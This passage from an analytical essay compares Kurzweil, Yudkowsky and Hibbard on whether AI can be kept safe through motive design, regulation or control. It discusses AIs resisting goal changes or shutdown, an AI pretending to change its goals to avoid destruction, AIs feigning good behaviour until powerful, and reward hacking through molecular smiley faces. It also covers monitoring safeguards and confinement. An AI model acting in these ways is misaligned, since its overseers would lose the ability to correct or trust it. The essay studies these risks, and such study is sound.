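The merger remained at the centre of Kurzweil's next book about the future, *The Singularity is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024). He describes it as extending the brain with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and predicts that during the transition "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt".

Kurzweil (2024) says more about safety in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from the book. He starts from the idea of keeping weapons under human control, but doubts that such control will mean much once people's own thinking is largely nonbiological, which he expects by the late 2030s. He therefore advises against relying on the distinction between humans and AI, and recommends concentrating on making AI systems "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing".

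Kurzweil now describes a technical research project called eliciting latent knowledge as a promising approach to alignment, the modern term for trying to give a machine the right motives. The project aims to ensure that an AI, when asked a question, gives all the relevant information it has and doesn't just say what it thinks people want to hear. Kurzweil grants that people wouldn't entirely understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions even if it explained them, just as the best Go player in the world wouldn't entirely follow a far better program's explanation of its strategy.

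This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's 2005 argument. A method for getting honest answers out of a superintelligent machine is a measure that a lesser intelligence devises for a greater one. By the 2005 argument, the project has no prospect of success, yet Kurzweil calls it promising. He also writes that humanity is "not doomed to failure in controlling these perils", which include superintelligent AI, although in 2005 he called superintelligence innately uncontrollable.

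Kurzweil doesn't mention the 2005 claim in the essay. His position is still consistent with a strict reading of it, since he doesn't propose a *purely* technical strategy. He says that the most important way to keep AI safe is to protect and improve "our human governance and social institutions", though he now endorses alignment research as a useful part of the work. He had supported technical work in 2005 too, so his conclusion has changed less than his reasons. He seems to have dropped the assumption that made technical work look hopeless.

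Kurzweil keeps the rest of the programme but words it slightly more cautiously. In 2005 he wrote that market acceptance would provide "the most constructive environment" for human values, and he now calls it "one hopeful argument". He says AI will reflect human values because "in an important sense" it will be us. But he also acknowledges that superintelligent AI would be so valuable in war and business that military powers will be tempted to race for it, and that they may neglect alignment as they do. He welcomes the first attempts at regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act. He expects early rules to contain mistakes and says the important thing is how quickly policymakers learn.

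Kurzweil's proposal still depends on AI arriving gradually. In October 2024 Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, asked him whether self-improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil said no. He expected progress to accelerate exponentially, but not to happen all at once in a fraction of a second. Diamandis also asked why the Singularity should take until 2045 if AI could match every human skill by 2029. Kurzweil answered that the later date depends on people expanding their own intelligence by merging with AI. A machine-made transcript of the exchange appears in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), a collection on LifeArchitect.ai.

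That answer exposes a gap in the plan. On his timetable, AI surpasses the best humans at everything by 2029, but people connect their brains to it only in the 2030s. For some years, then, the most capable minds would be AIs that aren't connected to anyone's brain. A device can extend someone's abilities without sharing her aims, so it wouldn't be enough for Kurzweil to point out that phones already extend their owners' brains.

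In March 2025 an interviewer at the MWC trade show in Barcelona asked Kurzweil whether people would lose control of AI. He replied that the concerns about AI "have actually been overcome", and that as people create more problems, they also get more powerful ways to deal with them. Earlier in the session he had given the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, which were becoming less frequent. But a machine that never made a factual mistake could still pursue aims that nobody wanted it to have. Kurzweil also warned that superpowers might use AI to control people.

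## The Friendly AI position: the first design must be right

Yudkowsky took the same view of barriers as Kurzweil four years before *The Singularity Is Near* came out. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any design that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it might work well for a time but would "fail utterly in the long term". He also told designers to assume that nobody can hold an AI back by force. Kurzweil gave up on purely technical strategies, but Yudkowsky concluded that engineers should work on the AI's goals, and wrote that they have already lost if it ever stops wanting to be friendly.

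*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that Kurzweil's notes credit to Yudkowsky, compares piling restraints onto an AI to charging at a door that seems locked but is ajar. People expect a machine to resent its orders because people resent theirs. Humans evolved the emotions that lead them to resent and replace a chief because their ancestors' food and mates depended on tribal politics for millions of years. Yudkowsky thought such emotions would not appear in source code by themselves. But he thought a machine without resentment could still have a goal that is bad for people, and that Hollywood had taught everyone to worry about the wrong faults.

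### Where Kurzweil found the two phrases

Kurzweil writes on page 420 that designers must "get it right the first time" and that the initial design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors". He is quoting *Creating Friendly AI*, where the two phrases make up a single entry in a table of assumptions. His endnote 45 refers readers to the Singularity Institute's website and to an earlier note, which lists both of the 2001 texts.

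The table contrasts two kinds of caution, which Yudkowsky explains with a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many cars as expected will pay the toll. A cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, and that most of them will be fifteen-ton trucks. Applied to AI, the accountant's caution assumes that self-improvement takes months or years, that AIs must cooperate with people to succeed in the world economy, and that someone can always unplug the first version. The engineer's caution assumes that an AI goes from modest beginnings to superintelligence in weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology, and can't be unplugged. The demand for zero nonrecoverable errors belongs with the engineer's assumptions. The design should meet it whether or not anyone expects that to be necessary. Yudkowsky did expect it to be necessary, since he thought a very fast takeoff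 was the most likely outcome.

The accountant's assumptions are a fair summary of the future that Kurzweil predicted.

Kurzweil also changed the requirement slightly by applying it to the "initial design", whereas Yudkowsky applied it to the first version to surpass human intelligence. Programmers could make mistakes in any number of earlier versions, notice them, and try again. The design therefore has to be right by the time people can no longer correct it, which is less alarming than having to get it right at the first attempt.

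The requirement is less alarming still because it covers only nonrecoverable errors. In a 2000 mailing-list exchange, a poster called Zero Powers asked who had ever got anything right the first time. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that zero errors was an improbable goal, although he had once written a large piece of software that ran without problems. He thought zero nonrecoverable errors "should be doable", because programmers can fix their mistakes while the AI is stupid, and once it is smart it can recognise the mistakes itself.

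Kurzweil's case against motivational design seemed to be that the designers are bound to make a mistake somewhere. Yudkowsky expected mistakes too. In 2001 he called programmer error "nearly certain" and told designers to plan for fundamental philosophical errors of their own. But they have to avoid only the mistakes that would leave the machine unable or unwilling to correct the others. That is much less demanding than avoiding every mistake, though it is hard to know beforehand which mistakes those are. The machine may also go through a stage when it is clever enough to resist its programmers but not wise enough to see what they got wrong.

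### Why a machine would keep its goals

Kurzweil's argument was strongest against motivational design if a self-improving machine could rewrite its motives as easily as it could get past a barrier meant to contain it. The Friendly AI school accepts that the machine could rewrite its motives but asks why it would. A machine considering a change to its goals can judge that change only by the goals it already has.

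*What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. The programmers later want to change the goal to painting cars red. Suppose the AI expects to paint a thousand more cars. Keeping its goal would lead to a thousand more green cars, while accepting the change would lead to none. The AI will refuse because it judges the change by its present goal, which counts only green cars. Its future self would be perfectly satisfied with red cars, but that doesn't affect the decision because nothing in its present goal refers to satisfaction.

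In general, let U be the goal the machine has now and V the goal on offer. The machine will switch only if

E[U | its future self pursues V] > E[U | its future self pursues U],

where E[U | …] is how much of U it expects to get in each case. Both sides measure U. A machine that pursues V will usually produce less U than a machine that pursues U, so the switch usually looks like a bad idea. Greater intelligence doesn't change this. It makes the machine better at predicting what would happen after the switch, and better at preventing it.

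Yudkowsky mentions an exception, an AI that wants to grow and learns that someone will destroy it unless it changes its goals. It might rationally give in, since a destroyed machine can't grow, though he adds that it would do better to pretend to change. The argument also requires the machine to predict the effects of a change correctly. The school's usual illustration is Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill anyone and so would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to, but he might still take it if it were mislabeled as aspirin.

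A machine that rewrites itself many times could damage its goals by misjudging the effect of a change. Suppose it makes a million changes and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goals without its noticing. The chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. To get that below 1 per cent, the chance per change would have to be under about one in a hundred million. Kurzweil's better argument rests on this kind of accidental drift, and a desire to keep its goals doesn't by itself protect the machine. That desire does give it a reason to check its work, though, and it may become better at checking as it improves.

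The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) generalised the argument. Drawing on von Neumann's mathematical theory of microeconomics, he claimed that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and grab resources, although nobody had programmed it to do so. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to do these things. Ben Goertzel, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, includes among Omohundro's "basic AI drives" a drive to protect the utility function, which is the machine's measure of how well an outcome serves its goals. (Goertzel is an AI researcher, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

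Omohundro described what happens "without special precautions", so he allowed that a carefully designed robot could behave better. Goertzel reports the drives as very likely in advanced systems, which is a weaker claim than that every possible machine must have them. The argument also applies only to a machine that has reasonably definite goals and plans its actions to achieve them. A machine that acts on conflicting habits might develop in any direction.

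Within those limits, this is a good answer to Kurzweil. A greater intelligence may find its way around any obstacle to its goals, but the goals themselves are not obstacles. The argument doesn't establish whether those goals are good, however, since it applies equally to a goal about green paint and to a concern for human life.

### Keeping the goals open to correction

The 2001 texts therefore treat the stubborn car painter as a badly designed machine. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to hold its goals the way a sensible person holds beliefs. If a programmer tells it that the sky is blue, and says the next day that the sky is a different colour at night, the AI should change its mind, because it believed the first statement only on the programmer's word. It could treat its goals in the same way, as its best guess so far about what being friendly involves, and would then welcome a correction as news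 about something it cares about. Yudkowsky calls this external reference semantics, because the goal refers to something outside the machine that the machine may have misunderstood.

He shows how this could go wrong in a series of short comic dialogues. A programmer tells his AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI starts turning the universe into copies of him. In the first version, the goal is fixed, so the AI sees no reason to listen when he objects. In the next, the programmer has changed the goal to his own satisfaction, and the AI offers to rewire his brain so that anything will satisfy him. In the third, the AI treats his words only as evidence of what a sane programmer would want and accepts the correction at once, but it has already converted the Midwest. In the last version, after more training, the AI asks him before it acts.

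Yudkowsky didn't think uncertainty about goals would be enough. At some point, which he calls the Bayesian Boundary, a machine understands people well enough to know everything its programmers might say. If it treats their words purely as evidence, it then learns almost nothing from hearing them. He wanted such a machine to care about the reasons behind a correction, and to follow the instructions its programmers would have given for good reasons. He also wanted it to be able to suspect that the structure of its own goal system was faulty, which uncertainty about particular goals wouldn't by itself allow.

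Kurzweil's worry is strongest once programmers can no longer change the machine from outside. After that point, people can correct it only if it still wants to be corrected. Yudkowsky knew this, so he insisted on putting the structure in place before then.

Yudkowsky dismissed barriers but still recommended some safeguards for the early stages. One was a counter of the AI's improvements to itself. If the AI normally made a thousand a day, then making fifty thousand without a programmer's approval would cause it to stop improving and alert the staff. Another was a readable record of the AI's thoughts that the AI couldn't alter, so that any intention to deceive would be recorded before the AI could act on it. Yudkowsky expected a friendly AI to help build these safeguards because it would know that it was new and untested. He regarded them as precautions against accidents while the programmers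 caught up, and would have revoked the licence of any programmer who talked about controlling the AI.

### Plans that need everyone, most people or one team

By 2006, in work published in 2008, Yudkowsky had moved on to comparing safety plans by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few refuse. A worldwide ban on AI is an example if a few people working in secret could still build it. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, countries or AIs to behave well, but can still work if some don't. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money to complete a particular task.

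Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. Kurzweil had rejected broad relinquishment partly because he also saw no hope of stopping everybody. Yudkowsky allowed that majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but said that they take decades and enormous effort, and that people forget the many movements that failed. He usually preferred local strategies, observing that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing world politics.

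Kurzweil's own programme needs most people to hold tolerant values and reject bad products. It does not need everyone to cooperate or any particular laboratory to succeed, and his timetable allowed decades to carry it out.

Yudkowsky said that a majoritarian strategy for AI assumes that the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe on its own and that a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. If both assumptions hold, ordinary measures could be enough, such as researchers copying each other's successes and laws punishing those whose machines do damage.

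Kurzweil has reasons for accepting both. He expected a machine that had only just reached human intelligence to be poor at redesigning itself, so the first AI shouldn't be able to overpower the whole of civilisation. For the protective majority, he relies on the precedent of computer viruses. But his gray goo scenario counts against him, because in it a single attacker can win unless a defence is already in place. Yudkowsky's 2001 table includes a similar concern, the assumption that one unfriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity.

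*Creating Friendly AI* raises a different difficulty in a passage about alliances. An AI of roughly human ability has good reason to stay on friendly terms with people whatever its goals, even if it wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake, because people can hurt it and have things it needs. That reason disappears once it can do without them. So a long record of good behaviour in the marketplace might show only that the AI still needed its customers. Kurzweil's market test would then work until the machines became powerful, and the people relying on it would have no warning that it had stopped working.

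Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky conceived it, is a local strategy. He thought the first AI to pass the threshold of rapid self-improvement might determine the outcome for everyone. An unfriendly one could wipe out humanity, and a friendly one could prevent any hostile successor from doing harm. If that is right, the character of most AIs does not matter, because the first will have settled the outcome before the rest exist. Yudkowsky also argued that assuming the first AI would have absolute power could help people find faults in its design, because a design that would hurt people if it had magic powers is a bad design anyway.

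Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have answered Kurzweil's claim about technical strategies directly. In 2007 he sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools and put Kurzweil in "accelerating change", which expects technology to follow smooth and fairly predictable curves. He himself sympathized with the "intelligence explosion" school, which expects minds to improve minds and the curves to break down. That disagreement was about how progress happens and didn't address Kurzweil's claim on page 424.

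The closest thing to a reply came in 2001, before Kurzweil's book. Yudkowsky was addressing readers who envisioned people and their companion AIs growing closer in an ever more complex society. He told them that it couldn't hurt to build the friendly AIs first and send them ahead to check. This advice is sensible, and Kurzweil could have accepted it by giving up only the word "workable" from his claim, but it assumes that somebody knows how to build a friendly AI.

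### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways a team might fail to build a Friendly AI. In a technical failure, the machine doesn't work the way its makers think it does. In a philosophical failure, it works as they intended, but they were trying to build the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky's example of technical failure is an old story about the United States Army, which wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it correctly sorted all the photographs they had held back for testing. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't find a first-hand report, and the story may well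 be a legend, but the fault it describes is common enough. He also used a proposal by Hibbard as an example, and Hibbard objected.

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is the early communists, who were sincere idealists and had no Soviet Union to warn them. If they had built a machine to impose their system on the world, it could have worked exactly as designed and still harmed people.

Kurzweil's market can help prevent philosophical failure, since customers may object to values that all the designers share. It seems less useful against technical failure. The army's network passed its test because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs. Customers who use a machine in ordinary conditions may likewise learn little about how it will behave in extraordinary ones.

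### Specifying and checking the goals

Early in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't yet said what friendly behaviour is. He summarised it quickly as eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he meant this for human readers, not as something to give a machine. His working assumption was volition, meaning that the AI should try to fulfil people's requests and do nothing to them against their will.

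Yudkowsky shows how much that leaves open by inserting questions into a passage from Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora*. In Egan's virtual society, nobody can interfere with a self-aware citizen without consent, so a citizen who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of years, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose death. Yudkowsky asks how the society defines self-awareness and consent, and whether the citizen saw his madness coming and could have authorised help in advance. A friendly AI would need answers to all of these questions, and decent people might disagree on them.

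Yudkowsky hoped the AI could do much of this work itself. A well-structured AI would learn what its programmers meant, notice where they had been confused, and arrive at much the same morality whichever team had built it. But he conceded that without some correct moral content to start with, it might not converge on the right answer, and he couldn't say how much it would need.

Checking the result is a separate problem, because Yudkowsky told designers to assume that an AI would probably succeed if it tried to hide unfriendly thoughts. He considered keeping a complete recording of the AI's operation, from which people could reconstruct its state at any moment, but replaying the whole record would take as much computing power as the AI had used so far. The people reading it would also need tools built without the AI's help. He thought only a very well-funded project could afford this.

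Mathematical proof would be better, and by 2006 Yudkowsky was discussing AIs that would be in some sense provably friendly. Goertzel, who in 2001 had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, doubted that this was possible. He thought a proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of friendliness, which he considered subtler than it might seem. Without one, a proof could show that the machine would keep its goal through every revision, but the goal itself could still be wrong.

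None of this made Yudkowsky despair in 2001. *What is Friendly AI?* describes making an AI friendly as a small effort compared with making an AI at all, though it grants that nobody could yet say for certain that it was possible. He had lost that confidence by the time he restated the one-chance argument in 2025.

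## Hibbard's reply: design the motives and regulate the builders

Bill Hibbard agreed with Yudkowsky that a machine's safety depends on its motives, but he thought the harder problem was the political one of making rich companies and powerful governments build machines with the right motives. Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to the university's alumni magazine, *On Wisconsin*, he published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, retired two years later, and then worked full time on AI and its ethics.

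Hibbard reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* almost as soon as it came out. By 4 October 2005 he had given it four stars out of five on Amazon, and he published a longer version later that month. He admired the book but thought it neglected the dangers of AI. He was puzzled that Kurzweil's section on dangers has frightening scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI.

### The objections in the review

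Hibbard quotes Kurzweil's sentence from page 424 and denies it. He writes that a greater intelligence won't always get around protective measures if people design it "to not want to circumvent" them. This answers the reason Kurzweil gives, because a machine needs a motive to get around anything, and a machine with good motives would normally try to keep those motives.

Kurzweil could reply that Hibbard has described the result he wants without showing how to get it. Kurzweil could then still defend his conclusion, but he would have to give up his argument about greater and lesser intelligence.

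The two men also agree more than Hibbard's denial suggests, since neither believed in a *purely* technical strategy. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) had told Yudkowsky's institute that the largest AIs would get their values from the organisations that own them. Companies would build machines to pursue profit, and governments would build them to pursue political and military power. Individual researchers might have the crucial ideas, but the dangerous machines would be five-billion-dollar computers that no researcher could afford. Hibbard thought only a government under pressure from a public movement could force the owners to give these machines better values.

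For the same reason, Hibbard distrusted Kurzweil's assurance that AI will reflect human values "because it will be us". He asked "But which of us?" and expected it to be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later "if they allow it". Without regulation, he thought, people would end up further apart in intelligence than people and their pets are now, while keeping all their competitive instincts.

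One answer to this, based on Kurzweil's forecast, is that an elite could hardly keep computing power to itself if it becomes as cheap as he predicts. But a head start matters more when progress is accelerating, and people who enhance themselves early might use their advantage to stop others from following, even if prices fall. Kurzweil is more cautious on this point in his 2024 book. David Honigmann, who reviewed it for the *Spectator*, quotes him as saying that people should work towards a world where the powers of AI are "equally distributed", which they wouldn't need to do if the market were going to bring it about anyway.

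Hibbard also thought people who merged with machines might be more dangerous than machines. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, July 2005) points out that people have to accept the motives evolution gave them but can choose a machine's motives. A person who moved into a superior machine brain would bring along human selfishness and xenophobia. Hibbard therefore wanted to allow such a move only if the person accepted new values that favoured everyone's long-term happiness. He argued that it would still be the same person, because the old behaviour would remain at first and change only as the new values taught new habits.

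Kurzweil, who wanted society to foster liberty and tolerance, could fairly object to a government that decides which motives its citizens may have. Hibbard has found a real gap in the merger proposal, but his solution is alarming.

Hibbard then says that one could also use "it will be us" to argue against regulating nuclear weapons, since people build and control them too. Kurzweil preferred an open market in AI to secretive government programmes, but Hibbard writes that Kurzweil surely can't believe an open market in nuclear weapons would have been better.

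Kurzweil would presumably call the comparison unfair, because AI can diagnose diseases and design medicines, whereas warheads have hardly any peaceful use. Governments can also guard plutonium more easily than software. Applying nuclear controls to AI would therefore be difficult and would sacrifice some of its benefits, but that doesn't mean a market would be safe. If a dangerous AI is easier to obtain than a warhead, there is more reason to worry about selling it freely. Hibbard himself was less restrictive than his comparison suggests, since he wanted regulated development of AI and opposed a ban.

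The influenza example is more awkward for Kurzweil because it comes from his own writing. Hibbard reports that Kurzweil and Joy argued in the *New York Times* on 17 October 2005 against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard infers from this that they preferred secretive government programmes for viruses.

The charge of inconsistency is a bit of a stretch. Someone can oppose publishing the recipe for a virus without wanting the government to run all virus research in secret, and Kurzweil had already accepted narrow restrictions of this kind in chapter 8. But he has conceded that openness should give way when the information is dangerous enough, and he ranks strong AI as more dangerous than viruses, so he would need to explain which parts of AI research should stay private, or why none of them should.

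Hibbard admits that some people will build machines with forbidden values. To counter those machines, he wants to put resources into AIs that comply with the rules and can "detect and eliminate" those that don't. He points out that Kurzweil recommends the same approach to engineered viruses and hostile nanobots, and calls those defences very difficult but necessary.

It would be hard for Kurzweil to reject Hibbard's plan without also rejecting his own nanobot immune system. He might say that the cases differ because people are cleverer than a virus, while a rogue AI could be as clever as the AIs hunting it. But he asks only that defenders against nanobots stay a step ahead, and well-funded AIs that started first might manage that. The plan still depends on Hibbard's first objection, because somebody has to design at least one powerful AI that really complies before it can police the others.

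### Happiness as the machine's motive

Hibbard based his alternative on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. The reward serves as the machine's motive, and in 2001 he proposed making it human happiness. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would gain reward when people were happy and lose it when people were unhappy. The machines would also learn to predict happiness, much as investors' programs learn to predict share prices.

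By 2005 Hibbard had refined this in several ways. He wanted the machine to aim at long-term satisfaction with life, because people who chase immediate pleasure often end up unhappy. The usual way to do this is to adjust how steeply the machine discounts later rewards. If it multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, a reward *n* steps away counts for γ^*n* of its full value. A reward fifty steps away counts for about 60 per cent of its full value when γ is 0.99, but only about half of one per cent when γ is 0.9, so a machine with the lower setting will put people's immediate wishes first.

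The machine also needs a rule for weighing one person's happiness against another's. Hibbard's slides, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, reject a single average, which might reward a machine for killing unhappy people, and compare the machine to a mother who values every child. In the 2005 essay he borrowed a principle from the philosopher John Rawls and proposed that the machine do the most for whoever is least happy. He also had it count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people.

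These two rules conflict. If the dead count as maximally unhappy, they are always the least happy people, and nothing the machine does for the living can raise the minimum. Hibbard noticed a similar problem with living people whom nobody can console, and wrote that machines might then fail to serve anyone else, but he didn't apply the point to the dead. In a June 2006 mailing-list message, he suggested combining people's happiness by a method such as averaging, and giving unhappiness extra weight. The machine could then still improve the total by helping the living.

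Hibbard thought the values of machines were a question for democratic politics, like euthanasia and the distribution of wealth. He didn't expect engineers to settle it on their own.

### A draft law

In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said everyone who had proposed regulating AI had failed this challenge. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement, but he proposed requiring any machine that learns, and can do at least *N* operations per second, to start with human happiness as its only reward. He guessed that *N* might be about 10^15, and he would exempt harmless applications case by case.

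He offered two ways to enforce it. Under the strict one, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Ordinary chips would be limited to a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N*, and would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. The police would recruit informers among AI experts, who would probably quarrel and turn each other in. Under the looser one, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors in their design teams and convinced them that the design complied. Treaties would set up international inspections like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out on nuclear programmes. In another message that month, Hibbard said that people who teach young AIs should undergo the same screening as people who control major weapons.

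This is a serious answer to Yudkowsky's challenge, though it has an obvious weakness. An inspector can count chips, but checking that a machine has human happiness as its reward requires a reliable test for happiness, which nobody knew how to build. Hibbard also listed developments that could defeat the plan, such as a project reaching human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second.

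In late 2026 only some of what Hibbard wanted exists, and the closest match is the European Union's AI Act. Under the text adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can evaluate the model and require its withdrawal. But the Act doesn't prescribe what motives a machine should have, and AI still has no equivalent of the IAEA.

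Hibbard's particular threshold would be useless today. He expected chips to stop improving at around 10^12 operations per second, but a single AI training chip can now do about 10^15, so lawmakers would have had to keep raising the threshold.

In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a letter the *New York Times* didn't print, Hibbard (2017) put more weight on privacy. He supported a rule that an AI may not keep or disclose confidential information without the source's approval. He argued that people will need AI to know a great deal about them to get its full benefits, but that the same knowledge will let it manipulate them. He gave Facebook's targeted advertising as an example.

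### The dispute over smiling faces

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's machine would be a disaster even if everyone obeyed the law. In a draft chapter on AI and global risk, he quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. The pictures would be much easier to make than happy people, and the machine might get the same reward for them.

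When Yudkowsky circulated the draft in June 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a neural network like the one in the story about the army's tanks. He argued that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a smiley face wouldn't fool it. He also said he had replaced the 2001 proposal with a better one, in which the machine keeps relearning what human happiness looks like, guided by whether those it currently recognises as human agree.

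Yudkowsky answered the next day that the tank story illustrates a general problem with any program that learns from examples. To the objection that the machine would be too clever to be fooled, he replied that people call the mistake foolish only because they know what they wanted. He argued that the machine is its code, so it can't treat the code as a set of instructions and reject them if they seem wrong. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody can teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, one programmer's frown will weigh very little against trillions of tiny smiles.

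Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, supported this with arithmetic. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every image into smiles and non-smiles, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled example eliminates half of those that remain. After a million examples the exponent has fallen by only a million, and an enormous number of concepts still fit every example, including some that count molecular faces as smiles and some that don't. Which one the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some concepts over others that fit equally well.

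Hibbard's reply conflates what a machine can recognise with what it is rewarded for. In the 2001 design, engineers use what a much simpler machine has learned to fix the reward before the intelligent machine exists. The intelligent machine may know that a molecular face isn't a person and still be rewarded for making such a face, so Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against that design. But his arithmetic shows only that the examples don't determine which concept a machine would learn, not that it would learn the disastrous one, and children learn what a smile is from far fewer than a million examples.

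The later design is better because the machine's idea of happiness can improve as the machine does. Hibbard thought it absurd to suppose that people would recognise human happiness more accurately than a superintelligent machine that was constantly relearning how to do it. But the design is circular, because the machine asks the people it recognises whether it is right about who is human and who is happy. If it ever recognises the wrong things as people, it will count their responses too. Yudkowsky predicted that it would mass-produce whatever took the fewest resources to make and still resembled, by the machine's own standards, a programmer saying yes.

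Another member of the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, raised the simpler problem that the machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that nobody would recognise such a person as satisfied with life. He said people judge satisfaction by whether someone is active, has love and meaningful work, and enjoys intelligent conversation, and that the machine would use the same criteria. He added that it would also treat what people say they want as part of how they express their happiness.

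This account of happiness is reasonable but very broad. Hibbard began with something a simple machine could read from a face and ended with something close to a good human life. The broader idea is safer for a machine to pursue but much harder to teach it. A machine that listens to what people say also has an incentive to influence what they say, which is the manipulation that worried Hibbard in 2017. He came to think that the original article contained a mistake, and in 2012 he wrote a note titled *The error in my 2001 VisFiles column*, after the magazine column in which the article had appeared.

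This dispute offers a better reason to doubt motivational design than the one Kurzweil gives on page 424, because the machine in Yudkowsky's example does exactly what its designers rewarded, without circumventing anything.

### Other assessments

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. Kaj Sotala worked at Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the survey isn't entirely neutral, but it covers rival positions widely. Its proposals for integrating AI into society include a heading for fostering positive values, and Kurzweil is the first person named there.

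Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that integration would protect human values. They observed that society has no reliable way to instil chosen values even in people, despite a long history of trying. Most cult members eventually leave, and therapy may make psychopaths more dangerous by improving their social skills. An AI with the wrong goals could pretend to behave well throughout its upbringing, and might become better at changing people's values than people are at changing its values.

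Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubted that the mutual benefits of trade would lead AIs to look after people. For comparison, Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which a horse could have kept its job, but that wage no longer paid for its feed. They also mention the argument that a slow transition could be as bad as a sudden one, because it would give competing AIs time to emerge, and those least constrained by respect for human values might win.

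Their list of the most promising proposals includes only part of Kurzweil's programme. For the medium term, they include merging with machines, which Kurzweil wanted, and regulation, which Hibbard wanted. They also include confining an AI, although Kurzweil thought a superintelligence would easily escape. For the long term, they favour having machines learn human values, which is roughly Hibbard's aim, and building machines with human-like minds, which is close to Kurzweil's plan to reverse engineer the brain. They leave out Kurzweil's proposal to foster good values in society and leave the rest to the market.

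James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, was more hostile to Kurzweil's outlook. He had interviewed Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2000, and in an author's note on the bookseller Thuprai's website he remembers both as "casually optimistic" about a future they considered inevitable. Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, says an interview with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke changed Barrat's mind about AI. Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention* (2013), was the most thorough case against *The Singularity Is Near* that Danaylov had read.

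Barrat concluded that developers were going about AI in the wrong way. On PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson*, Dawson summarized Barrat's view that AI was on its way to surpassing human intelligence and that nobody had any idea whether it would adopt human values. This view directly challenges both Kurzweil, who expected AI to take on the values of the society around it, and anyone who thinks engineers can build those values in. Barrat had less to say about alternatives. Scientific American's sympathetic review, *Our Final Invention*, criticizes him for spending only about half a chapter on what anyone could do.

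Hibbard's political complaint has lasted better than his design. *AI Futurist Runs Amok*, a hostile essay on Kurzweil's optimism in Diplomatic Courier, mocks the idea that the market will punish bad actors. It grants that Kurzweil understands technology but says he "certainly doesn't understand politics".

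## Can a lesser intelligence restrain or shape a greater one?

Kurzweil wrote that a greater intelligence "will always find a way", so a single exception is enough to refute him. Exceptions are easy to find in games, because intelligence helps a player make the most of a position but can't win every position. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a perfect tic-tac-toe player. A chess grandmaster who starts with only a king and two pawns will lose to a decent club player with a full set of pieces.

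Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this question with a counting game in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and the first to say 21 wins. Whoever says 16 will win, because the opponent can then reach only 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers. The first player can therefore always win by saying 1 and then choosing each move so that it and the opponent's last move add up to five. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play the game. More capable models did better until they found the winning strategy, after which extra intelligence made no difference.

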